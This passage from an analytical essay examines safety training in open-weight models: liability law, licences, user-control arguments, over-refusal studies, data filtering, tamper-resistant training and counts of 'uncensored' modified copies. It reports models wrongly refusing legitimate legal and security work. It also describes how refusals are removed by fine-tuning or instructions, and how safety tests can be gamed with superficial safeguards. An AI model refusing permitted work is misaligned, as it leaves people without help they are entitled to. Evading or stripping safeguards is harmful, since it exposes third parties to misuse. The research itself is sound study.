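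An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order sets no standard for refusals and cannot by itself repeal state tort law. An earlier report on open weights by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, listed a lack of clear accountability among the possible sources of harm.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would keep a modification defence for developers but exclude any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Every developer of an open-weight model knows that people can remove its refusals, so the defence would rarely cover that change.

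Under the bill, courts would also consider whether a model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal, and whether the developer had tested for this before publishing the weights. Following common industry practice would not be enough to avoid liability. Safety training would still count, but a developer would get little credit for training it knew was easy to undo. The bill is only a proposal. The Future of Life Institute presumably thought the bill's wording was needed because existing law might otherwise excuse developers, as *Robinson* would.

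### Licences and usage policies

Developers can also try to limit their liability by contract, which requires no safety training. Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that disclaims warranties and requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. An accompanying policy bans uses such as violence, fraud and the development of weapons. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that also disclaims warranties and lets people modify the model freely.

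These terms are better evidence of concern about lawsuits than refusals, because they have hardly any other purpose. A refusal might protect a user, make misuse harder or please a customer, but a promise to cover Meta's legal losses mainly protects Meta. A developer can also include such terms with a base model that has no refusals, as Meta did.

Contracts are a limited defence. The pensioner never agreed to the licence, so its disclaimers don't bind her. The fraudster may be impossible to find or have no money to cover Meta's losses. Lin and colleagues found that many operators ignore licences. If the Future of Life Institute's bill became law, a frontier developer couldn't enforce someone else's promise to cover its losses under the bill.

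A usage policy could still help a developer with the argument over *Lopez*. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent or remove safety measures, which makes it harder for a claimant to argue that Meta designed the model for use without them. The Apache licence contains no such ban, although permitting users to modify software is not the same as encouraging them to remove its safeguards. A court would probably also ask whether the developer ever tried to enforce its policy.

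### Do developers act as though they fear lawsuits?

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether safety training limits a developer's liability after someone removes it. The early lawsuits that Ramakrishnan discusses, against Character Technologies and OpenAI, concern chatbots that the companies ran themselves. They may show how courts treat a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not who is responsible when a stranger modifies a downloaded model. CAISI, a public body, has tested how well open-weight models refuse harmful requests, but it does not decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

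Developers may still be concerned about liability despite the lack of rulings. Lawyers often advise clients to take inexpensive precautions when the law is uncertain, and a few hundred training examples cost little. The family of a teenager named Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few weeks after the company released gpt-oss. OpenAI had already chosen the safety training for gpt-oss, but it could easily have foreseen similar claims.

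If fear of liability were the main motive, developers with more to lose in court should do more safety training. Developers' behavior provides little support for this prediction. Mistral released several models without refusals, although it is an established company in a country with functioning courts. Z.ai reported no safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, although it is a large, publicly listed company. Falcon3 ranked among the safest models, although its developer has no obvious exposure to American lawsuits. But these developers differ in their resources, customers and aims, so the comparison is a weak test.

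Law seems to affect practice when a rule is specific, as with China's content rules and Hugging Face's terms for Australian users. Tort law gives developers no comparable list of requests to refuse. It may lead them to do some safety training without much affecting what the model refuses or how hard the training is to remove.

Ramakrishnan warns that tort law can deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests a modified version of its model and finds it dangerous has created evidence that it knew of the danger. Training a model to refuse does not create such evidence, because the company can publish good scores for the released model and never measure what happens after someone removes the refusals. Developers' reluctance to publish tests of modified copies fits this explanation, though such tests are also expensive. OpenAI is an exception because it published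 tests of modified versions of gpt-oss.

Those tests may also help OpenAI more in court than the model's refusals. If the company can show that even a version without refusals added little to what criminals could already do, it can argue that the release was not careless and that the model did not cause the harm. Neither argument depends on whether the refusals survived modification. A developer that tested only the released version could show that the model was safe before modification, but not that publishing the weights was reasonable.

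The liability view has the most trouble explaining why Meta and Google published base models, which have no refusal training. A company that thought refusals were its main legal protection would have reason not to publish a version without them. Neither company could blame someone else for removing safeguards from these models, just as a manufacturer that ships a machine without a guard could not blame someone else for removing it.

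The companies might have a different defence for base models. As the National Law Review explains, New York's Court of Appeals created an exception in 1999 for manufacturers that offer a safety device as an optional extra. The exception applies when the buyer knows the product well, knows the device is available, and is in a good position to judge whether the work requires it. An engineer who chooses Llama 2's base model over the chat version might fit that description, but a teenager who downloads the base model out of curiosity would not.

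That defence is uncertain too. The Court of Appeals later split 4–3 over the exception in a case about a loading-dock machine, and the Federalist Society's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* presents the result as a setback for manufacturers. The exception also depends on what the buyer knew, which may matter little when the buyer harms a stranger. Meta and Google may have relied on warnings, licences and the skill of the likely users, or may have thought lawsuits unlikely. Either way, they were willing to accept the legal risk of a model without refusals.

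The new European rules could be used to test this motive. If fear of liability matters, companies that release models in the EU should become more reluctant to publish base models after 9 December 2026, or start testing modified versions more often. Non-commercial developers, which can use the open-source exemption, should change less. If both groups carry on as before, that will be evidence against the motive, though it will not show whether a court would count the models' refusals in either group's favour.

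## The case that it achieves little or belongs elsewhere

Critics of safety fine-tuning in open-weight models object for nearly opposite reasons. Some safety researchers think refusals that users can remove make dangerous releases look safe. Advocates of user control think the person running a model should set its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor, who with Lazar defended the training as protection against accidents, think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

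### False assurance

Casper and colleagues write that none of the usual protections for hosted models, including safety training, gives reliable assurance for a model that anyone can download and change. They add that when nobody tests modified versions, developers have an incentive to game safety tests with superficial safeguards. A high refusal score could itself do harm if officials or customers assume it applies to everything people will build from the model.

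Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain why the score doesn't carry over to versions derived from the released model. The developer tests the released model, but other people then retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools, and republish the results, which become the starting point for further versions. Nobody has to test these versions before people use them, so the models in use drift further from the tested one with each generation. Toh and Jain want regulators to check whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and to restrict access more tightly if they don't.

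If this argument is right, a developer should decide whether to publish as if the refusals were absent. In the notation used earlier, it should use H(without) − H(none) instead of H(with) − H(none). OpenAI followed this rule in its worst-case assessment of gpt-oss. With the invented figures from the earlier example, the stricter test overstates the added harm by 3 units, the amount that the training prevents. The overstatement is probably close to zero for a well-funded group seeking a biological weapon, but it could be large for impulsive bullying.

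The rule is sound for the most serious risks, but it concerns whether to publish a model. Safety training may still be useful once a developer has decided to publish. Similarly, a town might ignore a lifebuoy when deciding whether a lake is safe for swimming, because anyone could steal it, and still hang one by the water.

If the scores mislead people, we should find businesses that deploy a retrained model because of the original's results, or officials who cite refusal rates when they argue that a release is safe. Casper and colleagues and Toh and Jain infer the danger mainly from how easily models change and how rarely developers test the changed versions. This makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how often people are misled. A developer can reduce the danger with little effort by stating which version its scores describe, and reduce it further by also testing a modified version.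 Leaving out the safety training would end the false assurance too, but people who use the model as released would lose the benefit of that training.

### Who should set the limits

Eric Hartford, who makes and publishes chat models without refusals, set out the case for user control in *Uncensored Models* in 2023. His most direct argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his knife cuts what he wants it to cut, and he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should argue with him.

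Hartford also objects to the source of the rules. Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and so took on one American company's judgement of what to refuse. Hartford thinks that every political, religious and cultural group should be able to have a model that suits it. He adds that refusals get in the way of curiosity and of lawful work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Finally, he argues that someone who wants to train their own rules into a model needs to start from one that follows instructions but has no rules yet, so a base model won't do.

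Nous Research, which develops the Hermes family of open-weight models, has designed its models around a similar position. According to The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability*, the company designed Hermes 3 to adopt whatever world view its operator specifies, with no "latent thoughtcrime". On its page for a model from the next generation, *Hermes 4 14B*, the company says it aims to produce models "aligned to your values".

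To measure progress towards that aim, Teknium, Jin and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). A higher score generally means fewer refusals. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that Nous Research built it from, and 5.6 for gpt-oss-120b. These scores don't show how often a model refuses wrongly, because Teknium and colleagues chose the categories based on what other models refuse, and some of those refusals may be right.

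Teknium and colleagues reversed the scoring in three of the 32 categories so that a refusal counted as the correct answer. The three are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. So Nous Research also makes some of these decisions for its users. Hartford accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, and calls OpenAI's rules "pretty good" for general purposes. He and Nous Research object more to having someone else's limits on a model they run themselves than to limits in general.

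The obvious reply is that whoever holds an open-weight model's weights already has the final say over how it behaves. Its refusals are a default that the holder can remove, like the guard on a new table saw. Safety researchers worry that the refusals are easy to remove, but this also makes the default compatible with user control. People who can't change a model themselves can pick a different one, such as Hermes 4 if they want fewer refusals. The reply is weakest for people using an app, who can neither change the model nor choose which one the app uses.

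Hartford's comparison with a knife also ignores the people a user might harm. He tells users that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, which is true but doesn't help a victim who can't find them. If a default prevents some harm to other people and barely inconveniences the owner, owning the computer is a weak argument against it. The complaint about culture is stronger. Hardly anyone regards a refusal to help with card fraud as peculiarly American, but CAISI's testers found political censorship in DeepSeek's weights. This is what Hartford feared, that a government's or company's opinions would be built into a file that people run in other countries.

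### What wrongful refusals cost

Measurement can partly settle whether the default is only a small burden on the owner. Kim and Kim's balloon question showed that a model can mistakenly react to alarming words, and according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), strengthening safety training can lead to more of these mistakes.

The best current evidence on open-weight models comes from legal work. Courts and lawyers have a good reason to run small models on their own machines, because they can't send confidential files to an outside company. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four such models on 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They asked each model to extract the key information, first with no introduction and then after a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national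 supreme court. The table gives the share of paragraphs that each model refused to process, before and after they added the statement:

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

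A court clerk could hardly use Llama 3.1 for this job in English, and following the usual advice to tell a model who is asking would make the problem much worse. The clerk would rarely get a refusal from Gemma 4 or Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 is the oldest of the four models, so developers may have reduced the problem since 2024, but Apertus dates from 2025 and still refused almost a fifth of the French paragraphs once the user mentioned the court.

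Gemma 4 did less well on questions that sound harmful but aren't. On 1,000 of these in French, it refused about 6% with no introduction and 13% after the statement about the court. Qwen 3 refused almost none, so a small open-weight model can avoid nearly all of these mistakes. Kucherenko and colleagues didn't test how the models respond to requests that really are harmful, so their results don't show whether Qwen 3 also has good safety training.

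Computer security has the same problem, since people who defend a network have to discuss attacks on it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, refused 6.6% of them, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures include vague, generic answers as well as outright refusals, and all three models date from 2024.

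The three models refused some of the most urgent requests, including 43.8% of those for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% from students who didn't. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group's requests to leave out the authorisation, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap wasn't only due to harder requests. The researchers point out that attackers can use a model that doesn't refuse, while defenders bound by their organisation's rules often can't.

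Models that accept speech can be much more prone to wrongful refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken queries that sound harmful. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model tested. The queries are deliberately difficult, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. Meta's estimate for Llama 2, about 0.05% of normal requests, is probably closer to everyday experience. Most people will seldom notice wrongful refusals, but a criminal lawyer or a security analyst may encounter them every day.

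There is little evidence that safety training reduces a model's abilities more widely. Wallace and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If the refusals had been suppressing much general ability, removing them should have restored some of it. This is only indirect evidence, because safety training might cause a loss that later training doesn't reverse. Meta tested the effect more directly by varying the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness stayed the same. The main known drawback is therefore the refusals themselves, and someone who holds the weights and can choose among models can avoid many of them.

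### What a model can't know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, which would apply even if nobody could remove a model's refusals. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should open a document. The malicious content is in the document, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

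They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model that tries to judge such requests will help some wrongdoers and turn away some honest people.

The studies of wrongful refusals support this argument. Campbell and colleagues found that a claim of authorisation made refusals more likely. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models complied more often when testers claimed to be doing research than when they stated a harmful purpose. The effects differed, but in both cases the models responded to a claim they could not check.

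Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, although a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. A simple rule explains why these cases differ from email. Refusing a type of request does more good than harm if:

q × d × h > (1 − q) × c

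Here q is the share of people making the request who intend harm, d is the chance that a refusal prevents the harm, h is the size of the harm, and c is the loss from turning away an honest user.

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a persuasive email is a fraudster who would take $2,000. Suppose also that a refusal would stop one fraudster in ten and cost each honest user $1 in lost time. Refusing then saves an average of 20 cents per request and costs about $1, so the model should write the email. If the request openly asks for help impersonating a bank, perhaps half of the people making it are fraudsters, and refusing saves an average of $100 per request and costs 50 cents. When the request is for sexual images of children, nearly everyone who asks is a wrongdoer, and the cost to honest users hardly matters.

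The rule also suggests that open-weight and hosted models should refuse different things. Someone determined to misuse an open-weight model can get round its refusals more easily, so d is lower and the developer has more reason to answer ambiguous requests. But when a person in distress asks about suicide and isn't trying to get round the refusal, d may be as high as it is for a hosted model. A developer that uses a hosted model's refusal rules for an open-weight model may therefore be too strict about dual-use work, but not about self-harm.

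To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending the places where attackers use a model's output. Email providers already scan messages and block known malicious sites, and these defences work whether the text came from a person, a model or a modified copy of one. But they require an intermediary between the attacker and the victim. No scanner checks what a home computer displays to a teenager, and few people have a scanner for threats that arrive by post. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. They also favour monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, which works only for hosted models.

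Their argument is convincing for requests that look innocent, but it applies much less to requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. The proposals below differ in how far they would replace refusals.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Developers could try to keep a model from acquiring hazardous knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full set of documents and others on the same set after filtering out text related to biological threats.

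The filter first searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then read the rest and estimated whether each one concerned the unwanted subject, so that a public-health notice about coughing could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the language model and discarded every document the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

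O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the test didn't list the possible answers, the models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

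An attacker's main obstacle may be obtaining the training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 could run more. But the data and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute used in their experiments.

The method leaves a serious gap, because filtered models can still use information they are given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models used it well, and a model connected to a search engine could do the same with anything it found online. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of certain subjects, prevented this, but none of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with supplied text. The models were also small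 and had no training as chat models, and they were tested on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from laboratory work.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered its pretraining data for harmful content and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests and was trained on the full amount. They trained both models to stop refusing. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

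These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI kept half of the material in those datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it, and a large model may still learn a fact from half as many examples. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues was also better controlled, because their models differed only in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that could differ in many ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers seldom publish. Nobody has yet shown that thorough filtering works as well in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b as it did in the small models.

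Filtering could replace refusals for dangers that depend on rare, precise knowledge, and would work better because it doesn't rely on the weight holder's cooperation. But it can't replace them for most of the harms in this debate, such as insulting a minority or encouraging someone to starve, because these take no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which developers filtered out toxic text before safety training, and some of the models became easier to trick into bad behaviour. One suggested explanation is that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before it can learn to avoid it. Filtering is also difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may also discover a fault in its filter only after a long and expensive training run.

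### Training that resists removal

Other researchers have kept the refusals and tried to make them harder to take out. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this by rehearsing the attack. During training they repeatedly simulated someone tampering with the model, checked how much of the safeguard was left, and adjusted the original weights so that the next attempt would achieve less. In simplified form, they minimised:

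a × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The weights a and b set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the method could succeed by ruining the model, since a model that produces nonsense is useless to an attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to refusals and to hazardous knowledge. They tried up to 28 attacks, including many they hadn't used in training, and reported resistance for as many as 5,000 steps.

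Later tests were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, examined several such defences and found that evaluations can easily overstate their durability. An attacker needs only one attack that the defender did not think to test. O'Brien and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

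According to Casper and colleagues, the most resistant safeguards confirmed by outside testers withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning, compared with dozens for ordinary safety training. This improvement is real but small in practice. They estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Making safeguards harder to remove also helps little if one person removes them and shares the resulting model.

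Tamper-resistant training is meant to improve safety fine-tuning, so it doesn't address the objection that refusals are the wrong tool, and advocates of user control would like it even less. It might be most useful to a business that retrains a model for legitimate reasons and doesn't want to weaken its safeguards by accident, but the methods can't yet reliably prevent this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection added after pretraining soon wore off, while the models pretrained on filtered data still lacked the hazardous biology knowledge.

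### Filters that the operator chooses

Hartford wanted rules that people could add to a model themselves. OpenAI released something close to this in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that check text instead of chatting. An operator gives the model a written policy and a message, and the model returns a judgement with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy against discussing cheats, and a shop could write one against fake reviews. Because the policy is not part of the weights, the operator can change it without retraining the model.

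This also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since the operator of a service knows things about its setting that a model's developer can't. A law firm, for example, could write a policy that permits descriptions of violence in court papers. But a separate filter can't undo a refusal by the chat model behind it, so the firm would still need a chat model that wouldn't refuse to process the papers.

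OpenAI lists two drawbacks of these reasoning filters. A conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power on this kind of check. The smaller of the two filters is the same size as the smaller gpt-oss model, so a home user would need room for a second model to filter the first.

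A business that runs an app could choose filters that do much of what refusals do and suit its customers better. But among home users, those who want harmful output won't install a filter, and casual users mostly won't know they need one. Refusals come with the model file, so unlike a separate filter, they require nothing of the person who downloads it. OpenAI itself presents its filters as an additional layer and continues to train its models to respond safely.

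### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. It first gives access to a small group of testers, then perhaps offers the model as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues value the chance this gives developers to watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while they still can. A fault like the one in GPT-4o would then be noticed before the weights were public.

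Some technical schemes fall between a hosted service and a full release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that nobody else could run all of it. This slows the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model. But the smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion parameters, and according to Casper and colleagues, existing encryption methods can handle only tens of millions.

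Toh and Jain would make some of the stages permanent. They propose that public bodies administer three tiers of access. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights. More capable models for research and business would require registration and some monitoring. Nobody could download the most powerful models, and only vetted organisations could use them. This answers the worry about false assurance, since it would keep the most dangerous models away from people who might remove their safeguards. But it would also give up the privacy and independence that lead people to run such models themselves, and it would need the cooperation of every country with a leading developer.

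Staging a release by hosting the model first can inform the decision to publish the weights, or prevent publication, but it does not limit what people do with the weights afterwards, so an attacker can wait for them to be published. The hosted stage could still produce evidence that is badly needed in the debate over refusals, because the provider can see how many users are refused, how many of those had a legitimate request, and what they do next. A developer that published those figures with the weights would give others a much better idea of which refusals were worth keeping.

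## How much use runs on models as released

Refusals can protect casual users only if those users run models that still have them. Nobody has measured what share of conversations run on models as released (s in the earlier formula), but several companies publish figures on how people access open-weight models.

It helps to separate use on a business's servers, whether through a hosted service or an app, from use on private machines:

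s = h × s₁ + (1 − h) × s₂

Here h is the share of conversations that run on businesses' servers, s₁ is the share of those that use the model as released, and s₂ is the corresponding share for conversations on private machines. Suppose businesses run 90% of conversations, 98% of them on released models, and half of the conversations on private machines use modified copies. Then the overall share, s, is about 93%. If businesses ran only half of all conversations, s would be 74%. Modified copies could be very popular on private machines without changing s much, as long as most conversations run on businesses' servers.

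### Hosted services and apps

Hosted use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 11% of the tokens on the company's gateway in April, 29% in June and 36% in July. The gateway passes requests from business applications to AI models. The count covers only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it excludes, for example, a Llama model hosted by another company. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), the share reached a record 62% on 22 August.

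Token counts can be a poor measure of how many people use open-weight models. In June, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran one in production. Agents also use far more tokens than ordinary chat, and Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many per request as its predecessor. Some of the growth therefore comes from software working through long tasks whose output no casual user reads. But DeepSeek gained on Google mainly in consumer-facing work, and its share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled in July. Many ordinary people probably now use an open-weight model without knowing it.

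OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among hundreds of models, shows a similar rise. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models had grown to about a third of use by late 2025. They also found that role-play was unusually popular, and some people who write fiction with a model may prefer one that refuses less. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads, warns that the service has a limited user base and that its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

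Very few of the models on OpenRouter were modified copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an article in the journal Future Internet, reports that only one of the 529 models available there on 3 October 2025 was uncensored. This count doesn't show how much people used that model, and it misses businesses that run a modified copy on their own servers, like some of the 52 web services that Lin and colleagues found. Even so, s₁ is probably high, because businesses that serve the public usually want to keep the refusals.

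App developers also commonly use open-weight models. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and that 51% of those developers ran them in production. These figures support the idea that everyday users typically reach open-weight models through businesses, but they don't show how many of those businesses had retrained the models first.

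Heavy use of hosted models only partly supports building refusals into the published weights, since a business can add its own filters. These refusals matter most for small businesses that add no safeguards and for people who run the model at home.

### Downloads and private machines

No company sees what people do with models on their own computers, so researchers usually rely on download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Because downloads are highly concentrated, one popular modified copy can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

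Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Some software automatically downloads an old Meta model during routine testing, though hardly anyone uses that model. Someone who rents a new server each week may download the same file every time. For the history in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Hugging Face counted at most one download per person, per model, per day, which removes only some of this repetition. But a hosting company can also download a model once and serve it to a million people. The totals also include image generators and search tools. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, far fewer than most chat models.

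Many people download a repackaged copy of a model instead of the developer's own file. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined (14.2%). Repackagers often compress a model so that it fits on an ordinary computer, usually without intending to change its refusals. Their versions fall somewhere between the model as released and a modified copy.

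SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* provides rare data on privately run models. Over 293 days, internet scans for publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a program for using models locally, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries, about a third of them on home or telecom networks. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families. At least 201 machines, about 0.1%, used standard instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards.

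That 0.1% is a minimum, since the researchers could see only some of the instructions. It also isn't an estimate of modified copies, because a modified Llama still belongs to the Llama family. The owners of these machines had left them open to strangers, which a careful hobbyist would avoid. The scans show that mainstream model families dominate this kind of use, but s₂ could still be anywhere from modest to very high.

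### What the keyword search found

The most detailed count of modified copies comes from the Future Internet article. Its author searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". After removing image generators and other unrelated software, the author counted 8,608 repositories (each usually holding one model) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

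A keyword search depends on how uploaders describe their work. It misses modified copies with bland names, and it includes models trained only to write better fiction, since "roleplay" was one of the terms. The count also includes doubtful cases. The 8,608 repositories therefore only look modified, and the true number of modified copies could be higher or lower. Hugging Face had more than two million models at the time. Those 8,608 repositories together had about 43 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

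To see whether such models refuse less, the author tested 20 of them and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe prompts. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and the author edited them. They covered subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulation, and nearly all were plain requests without tricks. GPT-5 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, its grades for whether the model had complied matched the author's 99.7% of the time.

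The unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of the 50 prompts, compared with 80.0% for the modified ones, counting partial answers as compliance. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different prompts, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of this test. But the author chose the 20 models to cover the main families and favoured large and recent ones, so the 80.0% may not hold for all 8,608. The author also did not pair each modified copy with its original.

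People who use a model as released get quite different protection depending on which one they choose. As released, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek complied with 39% of the prompts, while none of the other four models complied with more than 18%.

### What the default is worth to people who keep it

Those prompts were requests for harmful material, which most people never make. For casual users, it matters more how a model responds when they are upset, ask about their health or let an agent read their email. Researchers have compared models in all these situations, but the models seldom differed only in safety training.

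A bad answer to someone who is suicidal could do serious harm, but a refusal can also leave them without help. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight chat models responded to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The riskiest answers mostly came from models that overlooked the disclosure, and some came from models that refused to engage. When the researchers suppressed refusals, the models engaged more, but their answers did not reliably become safer and may have become riskier. Neither training a model only to refuse nor removing that training teaches it to notice the danger and respond well, which is what someone in distress needs.

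Open-weight models can handle conversations about mental-health crises about as well as closed ones. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared five models on such conversations. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time in every category except self-harm, where the rate was 1.92%. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano gave inappropriate or harmful answers in 1.68% of self-harm cases and 5.26% of risk-taking cases. Llama 4 Scout, which is also open-weight, did worse than both, particularly on self-harm, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. These differences may come from the models' general quality as much as from their safety training.

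Training or safeguards designed for a particular use may protect users better than a general model's defaults. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared Ash, a mental-health app, with general-purpose models on requests that could draw out harmful content. On self-harm and suicide, Ash gave harmful responses 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 44% for three models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Ash also did better on eating disorders, at 8.4% compared with 18% to 58%. An app can also protect users through safeguards outside the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But it suggests that a business serving vulnerable people shouldn't rely on a general model's defaults, whether the model is open or closed.

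The medical evidence comes closer to comparing stronger and weaker safety training. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that base models refused 10% to 31% of harmful medical requests, while instruction-tuned models refused 37% to 75%. Even the model that refused most often answered a quarter of the requests. As with Llama 2, the instruction-tuned models had received all of their post-training, so the difference can't be attributed to safety examples alone.

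Comparing open and closed models as groups is less informative. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for robots that assist patients. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as the size and age of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model from OpenAI, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself make a model safe.

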